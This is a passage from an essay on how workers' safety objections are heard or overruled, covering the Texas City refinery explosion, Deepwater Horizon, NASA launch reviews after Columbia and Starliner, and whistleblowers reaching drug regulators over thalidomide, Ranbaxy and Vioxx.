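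The refinery did have to decide whether to fix one of these slow problems. In 2003 an inspector recommended examining the outlet pipes of a furnace, but nobody did. Near the end of a later maintenance shutdown, workers found that a pipe had worn thin, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. It ruptured in March 2004, and the fire did $30 million of damage. The investigators, who included two of the refinery's own managers, described an "intimidation to meet schedule and budget" and wrote that "bad news is not encouraged".

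That November the site's leaders gave all the supervisors a presentation called "Safety Reality". They showed photographs of the 23 workers who had died at the site since 1974, and one slide was titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The site manager also brought in the Telos Group, a consultancy, which surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Its report came out in January 2005, two months before the explosion. The consultants had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. Workers described hazards that remained long after someone had pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now".

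The consultants also explained why managers might put off repairs. Injuries and budgets counted for or against a manager immediately, but the results of neglected equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch". The refinery had changed leaders and reorganized more often than the consultants had seen anywhere else, so a manager could reasonably expect to have moved on by then.

Meanwhile, BP's refining executives had ordered another 25% cut for 2005. The site manager argued that it was too deep and won back less than half of it. In February, managers showed two visiting executives the survey results and the "Safety Reality" slides, and asked them to restore another $41 million in the 2006 budget, about 4% of the more than $1 billion in profit the refinery had just made in a year. Eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan included a warning that the refinery would probably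 "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

BP's executives therefore heard the objection, granted part of it and overruled the rest. They considered stepping in further but held back because injury rates were improving. Those rates mostly record accidents such as falls, which are common and usually hurt one person. They are a poor guide to the condition of pipes and valves, which rarely fail but can kill many people at once when they do. In a passage that Izundu quotes, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, wrote that BP "mistakenly interpreted" better injury rates as a sign that its plants were safe. The panel also criticized BP for giving refinery managers wide discretion without making clear what they had to do about such dangers, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly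 Texas City Explosion*.

The site leaders' remedy was also part of the problem. After "Safety Reality", they mainly told workers to follow the rules, although two of the three major accidents in 2004 had come from the refinery's processes and equipment. Because their plan concentrated on discipline, it is hard to blame only London for the lack of repairs.

Most of these warnings concerned the whole refinery rather than the tower that overflowed in particular. But when the tower was restarted, managers already knew that its level transmitter, sight glass and pressure valve were faulty. Nobody carried out a pre-startup safety review, which would have cleared non-essential people from the area. In the previous five years, operators had let the liquid rise above the level instrument's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and no one reported it. This closely resembles the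 normalization of deviance with the shuttle's O-rings. Someone with a veto over the restart could have saved lives without winning the argument about the budget, but only if they still saw a high liquid level and a broken gauge as reasons to stop.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 men and starting the largest offshore oil spill in US history. BP had designed the well, Transocean owned and crewed the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement that should have sealed the bottom. The danger built up over days through decisions that different people made separately. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling listed nine decisions that raised the risk, each of which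 had a less risky alternative. Seven of the nine saved time.

The best-known dispute was about centralizers, devices that hold the steel pipe called the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. If the casing sits to one side, the cement may leave channels of drilling mud. BP's early plans called for at least 11 centralizers, and one called for at least 16. In March an engineer asked the supplier for seven to ten, learned that only six were immediately available, and settled for those.

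On 15 April Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer who worked in BP's offices, ran a computer model that predicted channels in the cement if BP used only six centralizers. At first BP acted on the warning. Gregg Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers on the project, got a senior manager's approval to order 15 more, and a helicopter delivered them to the rig the next morning.

John Guide, BP's wells team leader, then reversed the decision. The new centralizers had separate collars, which Guide thought could slip and jam the casing partway down the well. He also objected that they would take ten hours to install, which would have cost about $220,000 at the rig's daily rate. Walz agreed and apologized for ordering them. Another BP engineer, Brett Cocales, wrote in an email that Guide was "right on the risk/reward equation". A chapter of the commission's main report, *But, who cares, it's done,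 end of story*, takes its title from the same email.

The line sounds reckless now, but the engineers believed that the worst likely result was a repair to the cement, and even Gagliano did not expect the well to get out of control. On 18 April he ran the model again, and it rated the potential for gas flow as "severe". The model assumed seven centralizers and used a wrong pressure, but the National Commission's lawyers considered it the most accurate one made before the blowout. Gagliano attached the result to an email and discussed the risk of channels with Walz, who raised it with Guide, but BP went ahead with six centralizers.

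The evidence does not show that heeding this warning would have saved the rig. The commission's lawyers wrote that no one may ever know exactly why the cement failed. They also found that the cement mixture was badly designed and that some of Halliburton's own tests had shown it to be unstable. BP had the results of a failed test from February but did not review them properly, and Halliburton did not draw attention to them. No one objected to the mixture, although people had argued about the centralizers before a decision was made.

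On 17 April Guide also complained, in an email to David Sims, the manager who had approved the extra centralizers, that BP's supervisors on the rig were at their wits' end over last-minute changes. They felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants", and Guide warned that the operation would not succeed if this continued. Sims replied that they had to accept some late changes and that they could talk after dance practice. The National Commission's lawyers saw no reason why BP could not have paused to let the planning catch up. But Guide also blamed the chaos on a "huge level of paranoia" among the engineering leaders, which suggests that Guide thought some of them were too cautious and that the email was not a straightforward safety objection.

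On the afternoon of 19 April the crew noticed that pumping mud through the well took much less pressure than expected. At the lowest pumping rate it took 137 pounds per square inch instead of the calculated 370. This made Bob Kaluza, one of BP's supervisors on the rig, uncomfortable. The team discussed it with Guide and others and decided that the gauge was probably broken. They felt able to continue partly because later tests would reveal any leak.

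The most important of those tests came the next day. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and checks whether anything flows in. If the cement has sealed the well, the pressure should stay at zero after the crew bleeds it off. Instead, the pressure kept returning and reached 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. A member of Transocean's crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", which does not exist, and BP's supervisors accepted the explanation without calling the engineers on shore. When Kaluza explained the theory in an email after the disaster, BP's head of drilling in the Gulf replied with several lines of question marks.

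### Why nobody stopped the work

BP, Transocean and Halliburton all had stop-work programmes, but federal investigators found no evidence that the crew knew about the multiple anomalies in the well, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety*. A worker who sees a colleague standing under a load can stop the lift without knowing anything else about the site. Someone on the rig floor had no such view of the well, because the relevant facts lay with different companies and in different offices. The National Commission's findings show how scattered they were:

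| Reason for concern | Who had the information | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cement mixture had failed a stability test | Halliburton, and BP's engineers if they had studied the results | BP's own cement expert |
| BP used fewer centralizers than the model called for | BP's team on shore and Halliburton's engineer | The people testing and monitoring the well |
| Pressure kept returning during the test | The crew and BP's supervisors on the rig | BP's engineers on shore |
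| A North Sea well had leaked after passing the same kind of test | Transocean's North Sea staff | The Deepwater Horizon's crew |

The North Sea case happened four months before the blowout. Transocean wrote an advisory telling crews to stay alert even after a successful test, but sent it only to its North Sea staff. It had posted an earlier notice online without alerting the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

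The law could have given one company more reason to bring these facts together. In Britain, a drilling rig's owner is in overall charge of safety on board and must coordinate everyone who works there, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016). Transocean, as the rig's owner, would have had this duty under the British system. American regulators had traditionally cited only the company that leased the well, although the rig's owner typically employed most of the people on board. The British rule makes clear that the owner is responsible for finding out about problems such as a failed cement test, though it does not ensure that workers hear about them.

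A right to stop also needs a clear trigger. US crane rules specify which reading requires a lift to wait, but BP's supervisors had no comparable rule for the pressure test. BP's head of safety, Mark Bly, told the commission that supervisors were expected to call shore about a puzzling result, but he could not say whether this was a policy. Four BP engineers and managers said afterwards that they would have insisted on more tests if someone had called. The National Commission's lawyers believed them because everyone the lawyers spoke to agreed that the bladder effect was not real, although such a claim is easy to make after a disaster. BP later made these calls to shore compulsory. A stricter rule would stop work whenever pressure returned, until someone could show that the well was sealed. Under that rule, the burden of proof would have fallen on the people who wanted to continue, and no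 one on the rig would have needed the confidence to contradict an experienced colleague.

Workers must also be able to stop work without being penalized if the danger turns out not to exist. At Texas City, the 2005 safety plan listed as a major risk that staff were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". On the Deepwater Horizon, the pressure came more from money and rank. A technician from another contractor told investigators, "Third party, we do what the company man requests." On the day of the blowout, a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run because of concerns about a measurement in the well. According to EHS Today, Guide replied that "we will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed". The suggestion was not about the cement, but if managers hold unproven precautions against the people who suggest them, people will suggest fewer precautions, including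 necessary ones.

Evidence that workers use stop-work authority to prevent major accidents is thin. In March 2011, an industry witness told Canada's parliament that staff had stopped work for reasons ranging from someone not understanding an operation to a hazard nobody had seen (openparliament.ca, 2011). One case involved a blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should close off a well in an emergency. This shows that workers do use the authority, including on critical equipment. But the witness gave no details of a fault in that case, and a company has good reason to mention its successes to legislators a year after Deepwater Horizon. It is not a well-documented case of prevention, and such cases are hard to find for either plants or rigs. Companies could produce better evidence fairly cheaply by recording, for each stoppage, what the worker feared, what the inspection found, and how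 long the delay lasted.

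## Reviews in which engineers could say no: NASA after Columbia

Clear cases of an objection preventing a dangerous action are hard to find on oil rigs, but NASA has some good candidates from after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of foam insulation from the external fuel tank had hit the left wing, and hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry. Engineers had worried about the wing for two weeks and had asked for photographs of it.

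### The photographs of Columbia's wing

Engineers noticed the strike on film the day after launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), it was larger than any they had seen, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. Bob Page, who led the group reviewing the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to get pictures from the military, which could photograph a spacecraft in orbit.

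Meanwhile a Debris Assessment Team, led in part by Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, began to estimate the damage. Boeing analysts calculated that the foam had struck at about 511 miles per hour. They then used Crater, a computer model of how deeply debris digs into the shuttle's tiles, and it predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The analysts discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated damage. But engineers had calibrated Crater with debris of about three cubic inches, according to the board's account as republished by Spaceflight Now, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger.

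The team agreed that it needed pictures, and on 21 January Rocha e-mailed the request to a manager in the engineering directorate. During a flight, such requests normally went through the Mission Management Team, which Linda Ham chaired, so managers later regarded this one as an engineer's wish rather than an operational need. Hale telephoned the Defense Department the next morning, and the military began working out how to take the pictures. Ham then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them, and none did, but she never asked the team analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its request to the Defense Department within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes that the board obtained, Ham explained that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it".

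A contractor's manager told the team that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. To get pictures, they had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without pictures.

Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and cited the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, from mission operations, offered to seek the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought the same managers would still have to agree. Conte raised it with a flight director anyway, who checked and called it "a dead issue".

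Columbia is a less straightforward case of overruled dissent than Challenger. On 24 January the team reported that its limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight, and two days later Rocha wrote that the last calculation had not shown one either. The engineers objected to judging the damage without pictures, but they did not say that the shuttle would burn up. Still, so many of them came to the 40-minute briefing on the 24th that people lined the hallway. The Mission Management Team heard about three minutes of it, without the charts. By then a flight director had told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

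Ham and her colleagues had grown used to foam loss. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures, and before the previous launch a flight readiness review had accepted it as harmless. During Columbia's flight, Ham looked up the reasoning behind that decision and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. This was the same normalization of deviance that had occurred with the O-rings 17 years earlier.

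The board found that managers had required the engineers to prove the situation unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it safe. It suggested that one manager might have changed the discussion by saying, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Managers had reversed the burden of proof in the same way the night before the Challenger launch. Rocha's team was in one way worse off than Thiokol's engineers, who had poor data to argue from, because it had to argue without data that NASA could have obtained.

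Pictures would have given the crew a chance, though perhaps not a very good one. NASA calculated for the board that a second shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready to launch by 10 February without skipping any tests. Columbia's supplies for cleaning the air could have lasted until the 15th. But the rescue plan depended on managers being certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight. Page had asked for pictures on the second day, which was early enough. Rocha asked on the sixth, and Ham cancelled the request on the seventh. The five-day margin might have absorbed a short delay, but the crew would also have started rationing later. The managers had assumed that nothing could help, and the board found that they never considered what they might do about the damage.

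### Separate money and separate bosses

The board blamed NASA's structure as well as its managers. The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety work, the technical requirements and the waivers of those requirements. A manager who wanted to launch could therefore waive a requirement that would have prevented it, as Mulloy had done before Challenger. By 2003 more than 3,200 of the shuttle's most critical items had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

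Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding, and the board found them "present but passive". When a colleague asked Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, about photographing Columbia, O'Connor deferred to the programme's managers.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the technical requirements and would be funded and managed separately from the programme they checked. Only these engineers could grant waivers. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff as well.

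NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health (NASA, *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority*, 2023). NASA's chief engineer delegates the engineering authority to individual engineers, whose funding comes from outside the project. Engineering managers at each engineer's own center sign the performance appraisal (NASA, *Technical Authority FAQs*). A project manager therefore has less power to punish an engineer for saying no. NASA (2018) reviewed the separate funding and kept it, but also ordered a search for gaps.

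NASA also created a formal route for dissent. An early presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, set three conditions. Dissenters had to have a sound rationale, think the disagreement important enough for higher managers to review, and specifically request the process. Merely preferring another option did not count. NASA renamed the process "formal dissent" in 2020, and a dissenter can now take it as far as the administrator, who runs the agency.

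A more senior manager can overrule a formal dissent. In 2006 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the shuttle flight STS-121 although O'Connor and the chief engineer had both said "no-go."

### Lightning on the launch pad

The next flight, STS-115, tested whether the burden of proof had shifted in practice. On 25 August 2006, two days before the planned launch, lightning hit the launch pad in the largest strike yet recorded there. *In the Hot Seat* (Kummer and Stevens, 2016), a case study that NASA uses for training, describes the argument that followed.

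The worry was about the controllers that fire explosive charges at liftoff to split the nuts on the eight large studs holding the shuttle to the pad. Nobody knew which way the shuttle would go if one stud failed to release. The boosters had been switched off, so they had recorded nothing during the strike. NASA's rules called for a 96-hour test of the controllers, but a hurricane was approaching. Every other group was "go" when Pat Lampton, the new deputy manager of the booster project, said "no-go".

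Over dinner, Griffin calculated on a napkin that the current could not have reached the controllers. Lampton asked what the calculation assumed. Nobody knew where the lightning had gone, so there were no reliable numbers to use in the calculation. During a break, O'Connor told Lampton, "If you're No Go, I'm No Go." Three years earlier, O'Connor had left the decision about photographs of Columbia to the shuttle's managers.

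At 2 a.m. LeRoy Cain, who now chaired the Mission Management Team, called a recess. Hale, who by then ran the shuttle programme, told the other groups to come back later that morning with any data that might help Lampton meet the requirement. When they did, an engineer, Cary Ralston, thought of the 400 temperature sensors glued to the outside of the booster motors. The sensors were much more sensitive to electrical surges than the shielded controllers, yet all of them had worked before and after the strike. This gave Lampton reason to think, without the 96-hour test, that the controllers were sound.

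The danger was therefore probably not real, and the case does not count as a prevented accident. But it shows that the burden of proof had shifted to the people who wanted to launch. Hale recalled that before Columbia "you really had to present clear and present danger" to stop a launch. Lampton had only a written requirement and no data showing that it had been met, but that was enough to hold the countdown while those who wanted to launch looked for evidence.

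### A broken valve and three reviews

STS-119, a flight of the shuttle Discovery in March 2009, is the best-documented case of NASA engineers delaying a launch that senior managers wanted. The trouble began on 14 November 2008, as Endeavour climbed towards orbit on the previous shuttle flight. Too much hydrogen began to flow through one of the three valves that keep the fuel tank at the right pressure, but the other two compensated and Endeavour reached orbit safely. In December an X-ray showed that a piece had broken off the valve's poppet, a tapered plug that moves up and down to control the flow.

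A fragment could puncture the pipe downstream and release hydrogen into the engine compartment, with potentially catastrophic results. NASA could not simply buy new valves, because only 12 certified ones existed and nobody had made them for years, according to Kohut and Cohen's *Getting to "Yes"*, an article in NASA's magazine. Inspecting the old ones was also difficult. Engineers could see small cracks under a microscope only after polishing the poppet, but polishing changed how the valve worked and cancelled its certification. NASA had closed the facility that could have recertified it.

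At the first flight readiness review, on 3 February, engineers said they did not understand the gas flow around the valve well enough to judge how likely it was to break again. NASA delayed the launch, and over the next two weeks teams fired fragments into copies of the pipe, calculated how fast a piece would travel and estimated the overall risk.

The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours. More than a hundred people attended, and new results kept arriving during it. One chart of safety margins still had entries marked "to be determined". Gene Grush, one of the engineers, learned by phone that staff at a NASA test center had been using the wrong material, so their fragments were softer than the real ones, and he had to tell the meeting. The pipe had survived those tests, but they no longer showed that it would survive a real fragment.

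Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, did not rush the discussion. O'Connor, who attended as head of safety, said Gerstenmaier "never let the clock appear to be something that he was worried about". Near the end, though, Gerstenmaier described how a delay would affect the space station and later flights. Some people took this as useful context, and a few took it as pressure to say yes. Gerstenmaier then gave the groups 40 minutes to confer and polled them one by one. The engineering and safety organizations said "no-go", as did some of the directors of NASA's centers.

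In 2009 the engineers gave their own answer in front of everybody. Thiokol had also taken a break to confer on the night before the Challenger launch, but four executives decided for the company during that break, and Marshall never learned that the engineers still disagreed.

The objection changed the decision. Harwood (2009), in *Shuttle launch put on hold*, reported that same night that Gerstenmaier and John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager, had both favoured launching but were in the minority. Marshall's engineers were among those opposed. His report is much better evidence than a retrospective article in NASA's own magazine, because Harwood wrote it before anyone knew the outcome.

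After the review, engineers returned to eddy-current testing, which uses a small electrical coil to find flaws in metal. They had dismissed it because the probe head seemed too big for the valve. Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, tried it on a poppet anyway, and it looked promising. Bryson and a team from Johnson Space Center then used a more responsive instrument to develop a reliable way to inspect poppets without polishing them. Other work suggested that small cracks grew slowly. Together these results supported a new argument that any crack too small for the probe to find would not grow enough to break the valve in a single flight.

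The third review, on 6 March, approved the launch. An unrelated hydrogen leak delayed it a few days, and Discovery took off on 15 March and completed its mission.

The engineers probably did not prevent a disaster. A launch on 27 February, the managers' target date, would very likely have succeeded. Harwood noted that only one of these valves had broken in 124 flights, and Endeavour had still come home safely. Tests had not punctured the pipe, although some turned out to be too gentle. Kohut and Cohen do not mention the new inspection finding a dangerous valve on Discovery, which would have been strong evidence that a fault was real.

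The engineers still had a good reason to refuse. They had found cracks in other valves in the fleet, and they did not know how large a fragment might be or whether a sharp bend in the pipe could withstand it. By March they had most of the answers. The delay lasted a little over two weeks and reduced a small but potentially fatal risk by an amount that nobody measured.

### Starliner before the decision

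Starliner was a harder test of the same reforms. Five of the capsule's thrusters failed on its way to the space station in June 2024, and that September NASA brought it home without its two astronauts.

NASA's reviews had not stopped the launch, although thrusters had failed on both of the capsule's uncrewed test flights. The Space Review reported that tests before the first of those flights, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than engineers had qualified them for. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, partly blamed the agency's hands-off contract with Boeing. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), he wrote that NASA had lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence. In 2009, by contrast, NASA's engineers could X-ray a broken valve and build copies of the pipe. The right to say "no-go" helps engineers less when they know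 too little about the hardware to see what is wrong with it.

In 2024 officials gave a fairly reassuring account of the debate over the Starliner crew's return. Russ DeLoach, then NASA's head of safety, told reporters that he was focused on "combating organizational silence". *Whither Starliner?*, in The Space Review, reports that after NASA decided on 24 August to return Starliner empty, officials described the decision as unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, which oversees Starliner, admitted to some tension but said, "I would not characterize it as heated."

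NASA's February 2026 investigation report, *Starliner Propulsion System Anomalies during the Crewed Flight Test*, gives a much worse picture. One person told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings." Others described colleagues berating safety engineers with their microphones muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) quotes a passage saying that leaders at Boeing and in Stich's programme kept signalling that they were ready to undock, which many people thought premature. One recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

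Both accounts could be partly true. The investigators wrote that relations improved later in the mission, after personnel changes on Boeing's side, and Stich may have meant the last meetings. People can also vote unanimously after an ugly argument. The investigators are more believable about the earlier weeks because they interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and several raised the bad behaviour without being asked, while Stich ran the programme whose leaders the report criticizes.

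The formal dissent process seems to have been of little use during those weeks. It allows someone to challenge a decision, and for most of the summer there was none, as officials said in August when reporters asked about rumours of formal dissents. The meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend all of them in case one settled the crew's return. An official told investigators that the teams had no clear path for resolving conflicts, according to The Independent's *Spacecraft that left astronauts stranded in space*. A NASA safety panel argued that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made it much clearer who would decide and how.

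### Dissent or a second spacecraft

The best evidence that dissent mattered is a short remark in the passage Roberto quotes. NASA's technical authorities, its flight operations staff and the space station programme all felt that leaders undervalued or ignored them, and it took "governance intervention" by officials outside the programme to ensure more analysis before the final decision. If the leaders who were ready to undock had got their way early in the summer, the astronauts would presumably have come home in Starliner.

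Ground tests during the extra time showed that a Teflon part in the thrusters swelled when it got hot and blocked the flow of propellant. Engineers could not predict how much thruster use during the descent would cause this. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, cited that uncertainty as an important reason for returning the spacecraft without its crew.

But NASA could act on the uncertainty because SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which was already flying astronauts regularly, could bring the crew home. NASA took two people off the next Dragon flight to free their seats, and the Starliner crew returned on it in March 2025. Some interviewees thought several leaders still assumed from their years on the shuttle that the only realistic choice was to accept the risk and bring the vehicle home, which had been true on most shuttle flights.

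NASA probably needed both the objections and an available Dragon to choose caution. The crew might have left before the tests were finished if no one had objected. Without Dragon, NASA might have seen the same test results and accepted the risk, because leaving two people in orbit with no dependable way down is also dangerous. Dragon probably mattered more to the final vote, since it gave even Starliner's supporters a cautious option with acceptable drawbacks.

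The second spacecraft also made the argument harder. NASA had hired two companies in 2014 so that one could keep flying if the other was grounded (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). This worked in 2024, when it gave the crew a safe way home. But the investigators also found that the wish to keep two providers had led the programme to accept more risk with Starliner.

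The flight home did not settle who had been right about the disputed thrusters. Two of them ran hotter than expected during the burn that brought the capsule out of orbit, but they kept working. NASA had turned off the software that shuts down malfunctioning thrusters, and immediately after landing Stich did not know whether it would otherwise have shut down those two. The Space Review wrote that neither the overheating nor the thruster failure on the crew module would have prevented a safe return with people aboard. That is fair, but a single safe landing is weak evidence of how risky the flight was.

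### What the engineers had on their side

| | Chance to say "no-go" | Who had to make their case | Cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia's photographs | None | The worried engineers | Some crew time, but managers thought nothing could be done about damage |
| STS-115 | Poll of each group | Those who wanted to launch | Up to four days, with a hurricane nearby |
| STS-119 | Poll of each group | Those who wanted to launch | Just over two weeks |
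| Starliner's return | Unclear until late August | Disputed | Two seats on another spacecraft and months in orbit for the crew |

The polls helped because each group had to answer aloud, so silence could not be taken for agreement, as it had been in the Challenger call and in Ham's meetings. But they still depended on whether leaders heeded the answers. Griffin had gone ahead with STS-121 over a "no-go", while Gerstenmaier favoured launching in 2009 but accepted the result. That kind of patience is harder to require by rule than a poll is. Hale put the Mission Management Team through intensive training after Columbia, which may have helped.

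Having separate funding and bosses protected people who objected and made it easier for them to keep objecting. Lampton, with O'Connor's support, held out against the head of the agency. But this independence didn't ensure that programme managers would listen. Starliner's technical authorities also had their own funding and still felt ignored.

In all three cases where NASA chose caution, doing so required fairly little sacrifice. None of them shows what NASA would do if heeding its engineers meant abandoning a mission or losing a vehicle. Photographing Columbia would also have required little sacrifice, but managers refused because they believed they could do nothing with the results. An alternative therefore helps only if the people deciding know about it. Everyone knew about Crew Dragon in 2024, but in 2003 nobody in charge of Columbia asked whether Atlantis, already being prepared for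 a launch on 1 March, could launch sooner.

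## Taking an objection to regulators and the press

Those who doubted Starliner could appeal to senior officials elsewhere in NASA. In a private company, the last person to hear an appeal may be the chief executive who wants to go ahead. An engineer who loses there can go to a regulator, which may have the legal power to stop the work and has no launch date or sales target to meet. The engineer can also go to reporters, who can't stop the work but can embarrass a regulator that does nothing.

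Taking an objection outside the organization works only if the regulator receives it, understands it, and has the power and the will to act in time. Objections have failed at each of these points.

### Two drugs from one company

In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati wanted to sell two new drugs in the United States. MER/29 (triparanol) lowered cholesterol, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it onto the market that year. Thalidomide was a sedative already popular in Europe.

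Beulah Jordan, a technician in Merrell's laboratory, worked on the animal tests of MER/29. By her account, her superiors told her to falsify the records of a test on monkeys. She protested without success and left the company. The FDA first learned of this in early 1962, when her husband mentioned it to an FDA inspector in his car pool. The agency interviewed her and sent investigators to the laboratory in April, and Merrell withdrew the drug within days.

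According to TIME's *Medicine*, Merrell told 230,000 doctors that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution", and almost half a million patients had to stop taking the drug. Some users had developed cataracts or lost their hair. TIME also reported that the FDA was bothered because some of the harmful effects had been clearly indicated in advance.

Jordan's objection reached the FDA by luck, more than two years late, and within about two months the drug was off the market. Reports of cataracts were already accumulating, so the drug would probably have been withdrawn eventually without her account, which mainly brought the date forward.

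Merrell's thalidomide application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist the FDA had just hired. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Merrell had to prove with hard data that the drug was safe. But at the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Before each deadline, Kelsey told Merrell that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period.

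Merrell called her constantly, went to her superior and threatened to sue, according to Capital & Main. The drug's German maker withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Merrell kept insisting that nobody had proved a link and did not drop its application until March 1962, according to MDDUS's *Saving Marilyn*.

Few refusals have prevented harm as clearly as Kelsey's. She almost certainly kept thalidomide off the American market, and the harm in other countries shows what would have happened if she hadn't. The drug is usually estimated to have harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Fewer than 20 American cases are known, most of them caused by tablets that Merrell had given to doctors for trials. Engineers who delay a launch can almost never point to a similar case where the launch went ahead.

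Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects. She first thought Merrell's data were thin, then worried about reports of nerve damage in British patients, and only later asked about pregnancy. Because Merrell had to prove safety, she didn't need to identify the actual danger, let alone prove it, as Thiokol's engineers had to.

She was also in a much easier position than most dissenters, despite Merrell's pressure. The FDA employed her to say no when the evidence was poor, her superiors supported her, and the company couldn't fire her.

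In July 1962 the Washington Post put Frances Kelsey on its front page as the "Heroine of FDA". MDDUS writes that advocates of tighter drug regulation arranged the article. Under a law Congress passed that October, a company must wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, however long that takes.

### Evidence that only insiders have

Drug regulators work mostly from data that manufacturers give them, so an employee may be the only person who can tell them that the data are false. In the early 2000s, for example, the FDA asked the maker of the antibiotic Ketek for another study because it was worried about liver damage, and the study turned out to be fraudulent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), doctors received $400 for each patient they enrolled, and the records contained forged signatures and patient data.

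Dinesh Thakur found false data on a much larger scale at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, where he was a director in charge of research information. He left the company in 2005 and wrote to the FDA. Thakur said the company knew about the problems and that its failure to correct them "left me with no choice but to alert healthcare authorities" (Associated Press, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, 2013).

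The FDA banned about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs in 2008 because of manufacturing problems and in 2009 accused the company of falsifying data and test results, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard. In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, as Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*. It paid $500 million in all, of which Thakur received $48.6 million.

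The guilty plea is strong evidence that Thakur was right, and his large share of the money shows that the government valued his information. But the first ban came three years after his warning, and the plea came after eight. The civil settlement covered false claims to government health programmes until September 2010, so by the government's account it may have been paying for substandard drugs five years after the warning.

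One reason for the difference in speed is that Merrell gave up as soon as investigators arrived, while Ranbaxy did not. Another is that the burden of proof shifts to the government once a drug is on sale. Kelsey could hold up an application because she had doubts, but prosecutors had to prove that Ranbaxy had broken the law.

A regulator may also believe a whistleblower and still leave the products on the market. In May 2010, FDA agents visited Cetero Research, a Houston firm that tested drugs for companies worldwide, because a former employee had accused it of manipulating data. The next year the FDA announced that years of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that the agency neither withdrew nor named any of the drugs. Worthless studies do not show that a drug is harmful, so there is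 a case for not withdrawing it, but keeping the names secret is harder to defend.

### Overruled inside the regulator

David Graham struggled to get his warnings accepted even though he worked for the regulator, in the FDA's drug safety office. He had studied the medical records of people who took Vioxx, a Merck painkiller, and his team found that high doses sharply raised the risk of serious heart disease. In November 2004, Graham told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. FDA managers said they had only given his work the usual scientific review.

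An FDA report linked Vioxx to 27,785 heart attacks and deaths, according to a headline that Berman (2021) cites in a law journal article. Such figures are estimates, because doctors usually can't tell whether a drug caused a particular patient's heart attack.

The FDA had a structural problem much like the shuttle programme's. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to restrict it, and Graham's office could only advise. The deciding officials could not accept his findings without concluding that a drug they had approved was hurting people.

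Merck stopped selling Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after more than five years on the market, because its own clinical trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug than among those taking a placebo. Graham testified seven weeks later, so his testimony did not get the drug withdrawn, although the case is sometimes told as a whistleblower's victory. He may have had more influence on a 2007 law in which Congress gave the FDA power to order new warnings and safety studies for drugs already on sale. He kept his job at the agency.

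Senior officials sometimes overrule their staff to delay a product. In August 2005 the FDA's acting commissioner indefinitely delayed a decision on selling Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites government auditors who found that senior officials were unusually involved in the process. Stronger protection for reviewers would therefore sometimes bring a drug to market sooner.

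### The fuel pool at Millstone

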